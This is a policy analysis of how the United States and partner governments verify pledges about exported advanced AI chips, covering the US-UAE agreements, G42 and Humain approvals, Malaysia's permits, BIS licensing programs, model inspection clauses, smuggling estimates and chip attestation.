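# Verifying foreign governments' pledges about AI chips: hardware checks, customer vetting and monitoring of use

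## What governments and operators have promised

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful ones, and the United States restricts where they may go. For many destinations, exporters need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Foreign governments and state-backed companies that want the chips have responded with assurances about how they will keep the hardware and who will use it. Many of these assurances are public, but few came with a public explanation of how anyone would check them.

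### Why Washington controls the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced computing chips and the machines that contain them on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS wanted to keep China from acquiring technology that could help modernize its military. A year later, BIS extended the license requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers could otherwise route chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

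The Biden administration issued a worldwide license requirement, the "AI diffusion rule", in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. The older license requirement stayed in force for most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. So a company in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh still needed a US license to buy Nvidia's best chips in 2025.

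The U.S. government worries that someone may move chips out of a foreign data center, and that outsiders may use the chips that remain there. A safeguard against one problem may do nothing to prevent the other.

Diversion means moving chips to a place or an owner that the supplying country has not authorized. *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure* (Gao and Hawkins) describes a suspected case from early 2025, in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Super Micro about the final users of servers that then went on to Malaysia. Malaysia's then trade minister, Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said Washington wanted servers to reach the right data centers and "not suddenly move to another ship."

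With remote access, a customer uses the chips' computing power over a network, usually by renting it. A firm barred from buying the chips can therefore train a model on thousands of them while every chip stays in its rack with the right serial number. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the seller ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It extended the controls to large-scale rental only in November 2026. There is still disagreement about how much remote use to allow. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) would stop Chinese customers from training advanced models or doing military work on exported chips, but they see some benefit to the United States in keeping those customers dependent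 on foreign clouds for other work.

These arrangements usually involve three parties. The supplier government is the one whose law controls the export, usually the United States. The host government is the government of the country where the data center is located. The operator runs the data center and uses the chips or rents them out. In the Gulf, the host government and the operator are hard to separate. The chairman of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, G42's Saudi counterpart. When one of them vouches for the other, the supplier government therefore does not get independent confirmation.

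A pledge is a promise by a host government or an operator about how it will keep and use the chips, whether or not anyone can check it. A pledge becomes a condition when a license, rule or agreement makes it binding and sets a consequence for breaking it. Verification means collecting evidence on whether a pledge holds, from sources that the pledging party does not control.

### The US-UAE framework of May 2025

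The two governments announced their "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" on May 15, 2025, while President Trump was in Abu Dhabi. The official text, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four short paragraphs long. The governments agreed to protect critical technologies under "a set of joint commitments". A one-gigawatt data center, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster, would meet "robust US security standards". The text does not list the commitments or name the standards. The governments also agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress.

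According to another statement from the same visit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with "strong protections to prevent the diversion" of US technology. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. That commitment is substantial, but it has no bearing on where the chips go.

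The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reports that the two countries would "work together to enhance Know-Your-Customer protocols", meaning procedures for checking who a customer is, who owns it and whom it serves. They reserved the computing power for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and approved cloud providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers. The reservation is fairly definite, but the know-your-customer passage is a plan to improve procedures and sets no rule that an operator could break.

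Two weeks later the UAE's ambassador in Washington went further. In the *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), he promised regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. This came closer to offering verification than any other public statement made that May.

The working group held its first interagency meeting on March 26, 2026, ten months after the announcement. According to the State Department's account, reproduced in full in UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, the American side called its commitment to supply chips "ironclad" but tied it to "demonstrable security compliance". Emirati officials said they meant to align more closely with US standards while keeping their own sovereign decision-making. These positions would conflict if an American inspector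 asked for something that the UAE regards as a sovereign matter.

### The November 2025 authorizations

By autumn 2025 the US government had approved chips for American companies building in the UAE, but not for G42 itself. G42, which had cut its business ties with Chinese firms in 2023, argued that it could safely own the hardware. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) details its case. G42 had built its data centers with only Western-made hardware to avoid a Chinese backdoor (a hidden means of access or control built into hardware or its low-level software). It kept computing equipment physically separate from cameras and cooling systems so that attackers could not get in through them. It screened customers, workers and visitors, and barred Chinese nationals from working at the sites. Sensors and logs throughout the buildings would let it spot odd swings in computing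 load, which could indicate that a customer was training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials its own detailed guarantees. One was that it would not buy equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

The approvals, issued on November 19, allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". This was firmer than anything in the May framework, because the approvals now depended on the companies meeting conditions. But the department did not publish the requirements,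 and it described BIS as still "engaging with the companies" about them. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the conditions are good ones. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the government to publish them. Under a July 2026 rule, G42 can now receive such chips without a license, at least until April 2027.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that the GB200, the model before the GB300, has about 2.5 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. By that estimate, 35,000 GB300s are equivalent to at least 87,500 H100s. US export rules measure computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the allotment has a total TPP of at least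 1.4 billion.

That was well short of a leading AI company's plans by the standards of May 2025, when Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy were writing. They set the threshold for concern about frontier-scale data centers at around 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years, and thought that tens of thousands of chips posed a manageable risk. They added that this many would still be enough for nuclear weapons modeling or sophisticated intelligence analysis. El Capitan, the US government supercomputer that runs nuclear simulations, has 44,000 chips.

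### G42's assurance framework of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, G42 published the most detailed assurances any Gulf operator has given. They describe one thing that exists and two that G42 intended to build.

G42 runs American chips within the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security arrangements. G42 says these include physical and digital access controls, personnel screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of regulated systems from others. It says they follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. A month later, the State Department called the environment "already operational".

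For the rest, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" an enhanced framework centered on a "common operating picture", a shared and continuously updated view of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It would verify the chips' geolocation and physical control, and give regulators a structured channel to the company. G42 also intended to track workloads cryptographically down to individual tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

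The day after the announcement, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 had "agreed to build" the common operating picture. Combs, in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, quotes Helberg calling the effort a pilot "on a voluntary basis". As Helberg described it, G42 had made a pledge, and it could slow the work or drop it without breaking any publicly known condition.

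Accounts differ on how far the work has progressed. In November 2025, G42 (2025) wrote that the chip licenses built on "a common operating picture" developed by the two countries, though it may have meant only a shared understanding. The State Department's account of the March 2026 meeting said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" one. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a page from July 2026 or later, says G42 is "piloting" it, but also describes the tracking of every token in the present tense, as if it were already running. Most likely, a pilot exists but the full system does not. Meanwhile, the UAE's ambassador confirmed the first delivery of chips in May 2026.

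### Malaysia's export permits

Malaysia has a large private data center industry and a record of smuggling allegations, and its main pledge concerns chips crossing its border. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry, MITI, announced in *Malaysia Regulates Trade of US AI Chips* (2025) that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance US AI chips through the country would need a permit. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act, which requires companies to give 30 days' notice when they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse an item. The directive behind the announcement looks narrower. The law firm Rahmat Lim, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), describes the directive's purpose as restricting chips that may be used in activities related to weapons of mass destruction.

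An export permit is of limited use without a record of the chips' arrival. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and has not required data centers to disclose their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. On December 1, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of the buyers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. To fill some of the gap, the government plans to make data centers declare their electricity consumption and the number of controlled chips they import, The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports.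 It has also said it will tell operators not to serve firms on the US blacklist.

### Four pledges, and who has made them

These promises overlap and use different words for the same things, but they amount to four claims that an inspector could examine one at a time. Suppose one company puts all 35,000 of its allotted chips into a single data center.

One promise is that the chips are genuine and will stay at the site. An inspector would want to know that each of the 35,000 chips is the one that left the factory, and that it is still there. The evidence includes provenance, the documented history of a piece of hardware from factory to rack, and attestation, a statement about a device's identity and software that the device signs with a built-in key. One percent of the site's chips is 350, or about five of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks.

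One pledge is that the hardware has no backdoors. Even if a chip is genuine and in the right rack, its low-level software or the equipment around it can give access to an outsider who has no contract with the operator.

The operator vets the customer that signs the contract, the customer's owners and anyone to whom the customer passes on the computing power.

Somebody monitors use, because even an honestly vetted customer may do something with the chips that the agreement forbids. The natural unit for measuring use is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour, and the site has about 307 million of them a year. If an outsider secretly gets one percent of those hours, it has had as much computing as if it had stolen 350 chips and run them all year, but no chips would be missing from the racks.

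The public record covers these four claims unevenly.

| Pledge | Genuine and in place | No backdoors | Customers vetted | Use monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UAE framework and related statements, May 2025 | Protections against diversion, in general terms | Nothing specific | Plan to improve vetting; access only for US hyperscalers and approved providers | Audits and oversight, in general terms |
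| G42's security claims, October 2025 | Assurance against diversion; locked-down sites | Western-made hardware only | Screening of customers | Sensors and logs that G42 itself reads |
| Humain's guarantees, October 2025 | Not public | No Huawei equipment | Not public | Not public |
| US conditions on G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Reporting requirements, contents not public |
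| G42's Regulated Technology Environment, in operation | Physical access controls | General cybersecurity controls | Staff screening and authorization rules | Continuous monitoring and logging |
| G42's planned additions, February 2026 | Checks on location and physical control | Nothing specific | Visibility into authorized end use | Token-level tracking |
| Malaysia's measures, 2025 and 2026 | Permit to leave the country; planned count of imported chips | Nothing | Planned instruction not to serve blacklisted firms | Planned reporting of electricity consumption |

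Diversion gets the most attention because the controls were first written to stop it. The pledges on diversion are about keeping chips in place, and none of the published ones covers whether the chip in the rack is the one Nvidia shipped.

Governments and operators have promised very little about backdoors. G42 and Humain have both made promises about whose equipment they buy, which rules out one obvious source of risk. These promises do not commit them to inspect the equipment they do buy, or to show that nobody altered it in transit or after it arrived. The published pledges on monitoring are far more ambitious, but G42 has yet to finish the most impressive parts, and it keeps the logs from its existing monitoring itself.

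## Turning a promise into a condition that can be checked

In May 2025 the UAE promised "strong protections to prevent the diversion" of American technology. Suppose an inspector visits the 35,000-chip site a year after it opens and finds 34,600 chips. The missing 400 may be at a repair shop, in another building that the operator owns, or in Shenzhen. The promise does not define which of these counts as diversion, set a limit on missing chips, or require anyone to explain the gap.

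A checkable condition specifies six things in advance: what the inspector measures, how large a deviation counts as a breach, what evidence the operator must provide, who may inspect, when each step is due, and what the penalty is for a breach. Leaving one out can make the others ineffective. For example, if an operator has a strict limit on missing chips but no duty to admit inspectors, it judges its own compliance.

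### Rewriting "prevent diversion" for the 35,000-chip site

The most detailed public wording is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, guidelines that BIS issued in January 2025 for data centers seeking advance approval to receive chips. BIS has since withdrawn that program. The clauses below use the supplement's reporting dates, 30-day limit and five-year rule for records. The other numbers are illustrative, and a negotiator could justify different ones.

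| Element | Clause for the site |
|---|---|
| Thing measured | The operator keeps every chip delivered under this license, identified by serial number, in the named building. It does not move, sell or lend any of them without written permission from BIS. |
| Threshold | The operator is in breach if it cannot account for more than 35 chips in total since the first delivery. |
| Evidence owed | The operator lists each chip's serial number, rack and condition, with papers for every chip that failed, went back to the maker or became scrap. The seller separately sends BIS the serial numbers it shipped. |
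| Right to inspect | Inspectors may enter on two days' notice, choose which racks to open and copy the records. |
| Timetable | The full list is due every February 1 and August 1. The operator reports any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days and keeps its records for five years. |
| Consequence | The seller delivers the chips in lots of 5,000. BIS stops the next lot if the operator misses a report, refuses an inspector or passes the threshold, and it may revoke the license. |

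The threshold is the hardest number to choose. A limit of zero would put the operator in breach at its first clerical error. A limit of one percent would allow 350 chips to go missing, with about 14 million TPP between them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under the remote-access rule of November 2026, exporters need a license to supply a data center that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A one percent limit would therefore allow more computing power to go missing than a data center can provide to those companies before the license requirement applies.

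Thirty-five chips come to about 1.4 million TPP. The count of missing chips has to run from the first delivery, because an operator allowed to lose 35 in each half-yearly reporting period could be 350 short after five years.

The 2025 guidelines called for evidence of the quantities and types of chips at each facility, and for an account of chips lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale. Quantities alone are weak evidence, because an operator with two sites could move the same chips between them and have them counted twice. Serial numbers make that harder, but a list that only the operator compiles still depends on the operator's honesty, so the seller should report too.

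The guidelines let BIS respond to a breach by revoking the operator's status, refusing it further chips or licenses, and seeking penalties under US law. The threat to withhold chips is much weaker once the last chip has arrived, unless the operator wants more. Delivering the chips in lots preserves that threat for the first year or two, when BIS knows least about the operator.

### The Data Center Validated End User program

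BIS had already tried to write such conditions into a general rule. On October 2, 2024, it extended its Validated End User program to data centers. The program lets exporters ship to pre-approved foreign companies without a separate license each time. Operators could apply from any country where advanced chips needed a license, except those under a US arms embargo. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the rule published in the Federal Register, set out what an operator had to disclose to be approved and its obligations to BIS afterwards.

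An applicant had to name its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and disclose any ties to companies on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist. It had to describe its guards, network, cybersecurity and staff vetting, and estimate how much computing power each intended use required. It also needed a plan to keep Chinese-made equipment out of the data center and Chinese vendors out of its supply chain. Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then voted. They had to agree unanimously to admit an applicant, but a majority could later remove it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*.

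BIS wrote that the applicant's government would also "need to engage" the Commerce and State departments and give assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. It is hard to tell how firm this requirement was, because the same rule treats the assurances as one factor in the evaluation, and BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) describes them only as something the program "may" include. BIS did not publish a model assurance, so a government could have satisfied this part of the process with a sentence as vague as the UAE's.

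The operator's duties were firmer. It had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report to BIS by January 15 and July 15 each year. Each report would cover the chips in stock, the date and recipient of each delivery, and how the operator and each customer were using the computing power. Chips could move within the country only to another approved site of the same operator. BIS would put any further conditions in a letter to the company. The examples BIS gave included barring anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List and capping the computing power that certain foreign customers could use.

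These duties provided a measure, evidence, a right to inspect and a timetable, but set no threshold for missing chips and no time limit for giving an inspector access.

In January 2025 BIS rewrote the program as part of the AI diffusion rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the two tracks it created, one for American and some allied companies building around the world and another for companies building in specified countries up to a specified scale. The new guidelines, from which the model clauses borrow, were much more exact. An outside assessor accredited under the US government's cloud security program had to certify the site's security every year. The server core could have no windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to document who held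 the chips at each stage of shipment and inspect them on arrival. People who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could not have unescorted access.

An inspector can test a 15-minute response by setting off the alarm. Other parts of the guidelines were vaguer. BIS prohibited transfers to certain people "presenting a high risk" of diverting chips to China, without defining the risk. It also required "procedures" to prevent seizure of the chips. An inspector could confirm that the operator had written procedures, but they will not stop the host government, which is the party best placed to seize 35,000 chips.

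None of this was tested for long, if at all. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the data center program, according to Holland & Knight. The repeal took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

It is not known whether BIS ever admitted a data center. In 2024 it promised to name each one, with its location, in the regulations. The list it published on the program's first day contains only companies approved under the older program for China and India, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, as expected that early. There is no known announcement of a later admission, and no known official statement that there were none. Probably none was admitted, since the original program ran for only three and a half months before the rewrite, and BIS shelved the rewrite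 four months after that.

### A license, an agreement or a published program

The same clause can sit in different legal instruments, and the choice affects who must obey it and who can read it.

An individual license is the quickest to tailor. BIS can ask more of an operator with Chinese customers than of one without them, and it can tighten the terms for the next shipment. The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain worked roughly this way. The weakness is that the host government is not a party to the license, so an operator can promise to admit American inspectors but cannot issue their visas or overrule a ministry that objects.

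An agreement between governments can deal with that. The host can commit its customs service to share import records and its courts to recognize the inspectors' rights. BIS's 2025 guidelines required a government-to-government arrangement before a company from outside a group of close US allies could join the country-specific track. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status. Such agreements are hard to enforce. The US-UAE relationship also includes military bases and a $1.4 trillion investment pledge, as EnterpriseAM noted in November 2026. An American official who finds 400 chips missing will have to consider whether they are worth a dispute that could affect the rest of the relationship.

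G42's Regulated Technology Environment is backed by an intergovernmental assurance agreement, which is a hybrid of these. When Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, the companies said that a binding agreement, with assurances to the US and UAE governments, backed their partnership. They did not publish the text with the announcement, so the public cannot tell how many of the six elements it contains. The agreement may still matter beyond G42. In *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the compliance frameworks that some UAE companies built for earlier authorizations to shape what Washington asks of others in the region.

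A published program offers every applicant the same terms and lets outsiders find the gaps in them. An operator can design a building to meet the standard before applying. BIS created its data center program, rewrote it, stopped enforcing the rewrite and repealed the entire program within 26 months, so the American record does not support the theory that a published program is more stable than a private bargain.

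The January 2025 design combined a public minimum standard for everyone, an agreement with the host government, and a licensing decision on each company. That structure seems right for a 35,000-chip site, whatever one thinks of the particular rules. The license binds the operator, the agreement gives inspectors access, and the public minimum makes it harder to bargain away the requirements in either.

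### What the July 2026 rule changed for the UAE

The United States took a different approach with the UAE. On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the country into a group of close export-control partners and let a short list of recipients import advanced chips without a license (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*).

| Recipient in the UAE | License for advanced chips |
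|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | Not needed |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Not needed until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| All others, including state-owned corporations and government contractors that are not on the list | Needed |

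The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. The buyer and any middleman need not be. It is less clear whether a customer that rents G42's chips over a network is an "end user", though BIS's old advice on rentals suggests that such a customer did not count. The November 2026 rule keeps the exemption for approved UAE entities but separately limits remote access and requires customer vetting.

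Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, each of which could have blocked an applicant to the 2024 program, have no formal vote.

The rules in part 744 of the export regulations, which require a license for certain uses and users wherever they are, still apply after approval. They cover weapons programs, companies on the Entity List and, since November, data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morgan Lewis adds that the general bans on evasion and on dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation also apply. An exporter that ships chips to G42 knowing they will be passed to a blacklisted firm therefore still commits an offense.

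But part 744 mostly restricts what exporters may knowingly do, and it does not give BIS regular evidence about a particular building. G42's entry on the list contains little of what the six elements require. It sets no limit on the number of chips, so G42's imports are no longer capped at 35,000. It also names no building, because the address field for both companies contains only the word "reserved". The rule attaches no inventory report, security standard or right of inspection to the approval. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and may have obtained such commitments privately, but the published rule does not make the approval depend on them.

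### The deadline of April 6, 2027

The only element the rule specifies for G42 is a date. In the explanatory part of the rule, BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply for approval again. The binding text does not mention becoming U.S. companies. It automatically ends both companies' authorization on that day unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

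Even if G42 changed its nationality in time, BIS would apparently still have to act, either by giving notice or by adding G42 to the list of American companies. If G42 stays Emirati and wants a decision before the exemption ends, it should apply by early March.

BIS did not define "U.S. companies". EnterpriseAM cited export-control specialists who had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could comply. The term might require G42 to incorporate in an American state, sell a majority stake to an American company, or place the most sensitive parts of its business under a separate American-controlled board. These would affect verification very differently. An inspector would learn nothing about the chips from a new certificate of incorporation. American control of the data centers might help a good deal, because US authorities could then demand records directly from the owner.

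That is also why G42 might refuse. The company sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want to keep their data out of reach of foreign law. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" that pitch. G42 has reportedly held exploratory talks about selling a majority interest. In public it says only that it will comply with all applicable requirements.

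The outlet suggests that Washington may want the clause as a checkpoint in case technology leaks to China, as a bargaining chip in wider economic talks, or as a way to get a stake in the company. The deadline works as a security condition only if it is a checkpoint and BIS tells G42 what it must show. An expiry date is otherwise useful because the exemption ends unless BIS decides to continue it, so BIS does not have to prove a breach to stop shipments, as it usually would. If BIS tied renewal to a clean inventory and a completed inspection, it would have most of what a checkable condition requires, with little new law.

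### Which conditions outlive the license

BIS lifted the license requirement for G42 in July 2026 but did not say in the new rule what would happen to the conditions attached to the November 2025 approval.

Under BIS's 2024 data center program, conditions attached to an item stopped binding the data center once the item no longer needed a license for that destination. The operator remained liable for earlier violations, and BIS could still review the records of earlier shipments. This clause covered only members of the program, but the general licensing rules, in section 750.7 of the export regulations, have long contained a similar one for individual licenses.

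On that reading, G42's duty to send BIS reports under its license probably ended in July 2026, even for chips that had already arrived. But a lawyer could argue that the license requirement has not gone away, because chips bound for the UAE still generally need a license and G42 is exempt only as a named recipient and only for a time. BIS could settle the question with brief guidance.

Commitments that never depended on the license should continue without it. These include the assurance agreement with Microsoft, unless its terms provide otherwise, and the part 744 rules. G42's voluntary promises of February 2026 also stand, though voluntary promises offer limited assurance. The July rule covers only the UAE, so Humain's conditions in Saudi Arabia are unchanged.

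This complicates inspections of the 35,000-chip site. One rack may hold chips that arrived under a license with conditions, and the next may hold identical chips that arrived without one. If the exemption lapses in April 2027, a third group may follow under a new license. Inspectors would need serial numbers and delivery dates to tell the groups apart. A government that wants its conditions to last should write them to apply to each chip until it is scrapped, and should repeat them in a contract or agreement that does not end when the export rules change.

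### Should the conditions be public?

There is a reasonable case for keeping the terms secret. A list of sensors, guard shifts and inspection methods would help a thief or a foreign intelligence service. Customer names and delivery schedules are commercially valuable. Secrecy may also make stricter terms possible, because a Gulf government that sees foreign inspectors as an affront to its sovereignty might agree to them only in private. If customers know the exact level of computing use that triggers a report, some will stay just below it.

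The Middle East Institute argues for publishing the terms mainly on commercial grounds. Chipmakers and data center companies would know what to build, and every trusted partner would work to the same standard. Publication would also help verification. When the terms are secret, outsiders and the next country seeking a deal cannot tell a strict condition from an empty one, and officials face fewer questions if they waive or forget a requirement.

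The US government's practice weakens the case for complete secrecy. In 2025 it published the alarm response time it expected. In January 2026 it published conditions for certain chip sales to China in the Federal Register (2026). A product's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Since Washington can publish terms for sales to its main rival, there seems to be little reason it could not publish them for sales to a partner.

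Most of what needs protection is specific to a site, and BIS could withhold it while publishing the rest. For the 35,000-chip site, the public version of the license would contain the limit of 35 missing chips, the requirement to report in February and August, the right to enter on two days' notice and the penalty. The floor plan, the customer names and the racks inspectors plan to open would stay in a confidential annex. BIS could also publish, twice a year, whether the operator filed its report and whether an inspection took place. This would show whether anyone was using the powers in the license, without revealing anything useful to a thief.

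## Confirming that the chips are genuine and still in place

Under the model license for the 35,000-chip site, the operator lists every chip twice a year. An inspector has to compare that list with records that other companies made and with the chips in the racks. How many chips to check, and how closely, depends partly on past smuggling patterns.

### How many chips have gone missing

Smugglers moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Its 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median equals about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time, or as much as seven or eight sites with 35,000 GB300s each. The estimate covers only hardware that entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

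Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China from both the supply side and the Chinese market. For the supply-side estimate, it started with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the Chinese-market estimate, it multiplied the likely number of gray-market vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use a vendor. This gave about 700,000. Both figures came from simulations that repeatedly draw a random value for each uncertain number, and Epoch AI averaged the draws to get its final estimate.

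The estimated share of smuggling that is detected is the least reliable number. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. The two methods also use several of the same cases. Averaging their results narrows the range, perhaps by more than the evidence justifies.

Two unproven cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. One concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

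The other is a criminal case from March 2026. Prosecutors allege that three men, including a co-founder of an American server maker, conspired to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them allegedly went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. The men are presumed innocent.

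If the two cases are typical, the main danger is a company that diverts a large share of the chips it buys, which an inspector can discover quickly. But they may not be typical, because large schemes may be easier for journalists and prosecutors to find. A state-backed operator diverting chips from a closely watched site would probably take fewer.

### One server from factory to scrap

Each advanced AI chip leaves the factory with a serial number and a secret cryptographic key built into it. A server builder such as Dell then installs several chips in one server, which has its own serial number. If the builder records which chips went into which server, any later document that lists the server's serial number also identifies the chips inside.

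| Stage | Record it should leave | Who makes the record |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number of the chip, and the public code that matches its secret key | Chipmaker |
| Assembly | List of the chips in each server | Server builder |
| Sale and export | License or exemption, invoice, end-use statement, electronic export filing | Seller or exporter |
| Transport | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data, customs declarations | Carrier and customs agencies |
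| Arrival | Receipt with serial numbers and the condition of the packaging | Operator |
| Installation | Rack position, and a signed reply from each chip once it has power | Operator and chipmaker |
| Repair | Serial numbers of the chip that came out and the one that went in | Operator and repairer |
| Disposal | Receipt from the chipmaker, or a report from someone who watched the destruction | Chipmaker or outside witness |

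Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that auditors pick chips at random and trace each one through its shipping papers. They rate this as a weak check on its own, because a determined smuggler can forge documents or hide behind shell companies. Each resale also makes a chip harder to trace, and Nvidia sells through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Under US rules, the original seller is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knew of the reseller's plans. For sales to a large state-backed site, the license can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring the operator to buy directly from the server builder.

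Trade records are most useful when two parties with different interests report the same shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, so investigators can use the gap to decide where to look but not to establish who broke the law.

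A seller's records end at the first customer. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, confirmed that Blackwell servers reportedly found in a Shanghai data center had first gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. An investigator would need a later record, such as an export permit or a signed reply from the chips, to learn where the servers went next.

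BIS has a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its export filings and license applications show how much a company has received over time, not what it has now. Unlike the repealed data center program, the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

Installation is the best time to use attestation to match each chip to its records. The inspector, or a service run by the chipmaker, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key that the chipmaker recorded at the factory. The number is new each time, so replaying an old reply doesn't work. A valid reply is much better evidence than a serial number on a label, which is easy to copy.

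Chips also leave the racks for ordinary reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the 35,000-chip site would replace about 160 chips a year and nearly 800 in five years. The license lets the operator lose track of only 35 chips, so the operator needs good records for the rest. Without them, an operator could pass off several hundred stolen chips as broken ones.

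A broken chip often cannot sign anything, so disposal is the hardest stage to document. The best evidence is probably a receipt from the chipmaker, which can compare the broken chip with its factory records and stop accepting the chip's key. An operator that prefers to scrap chips locally could ask an outside inspector to identify each chip and watch its destruction. The operator's own certificate adds almost nothing to its original promise.

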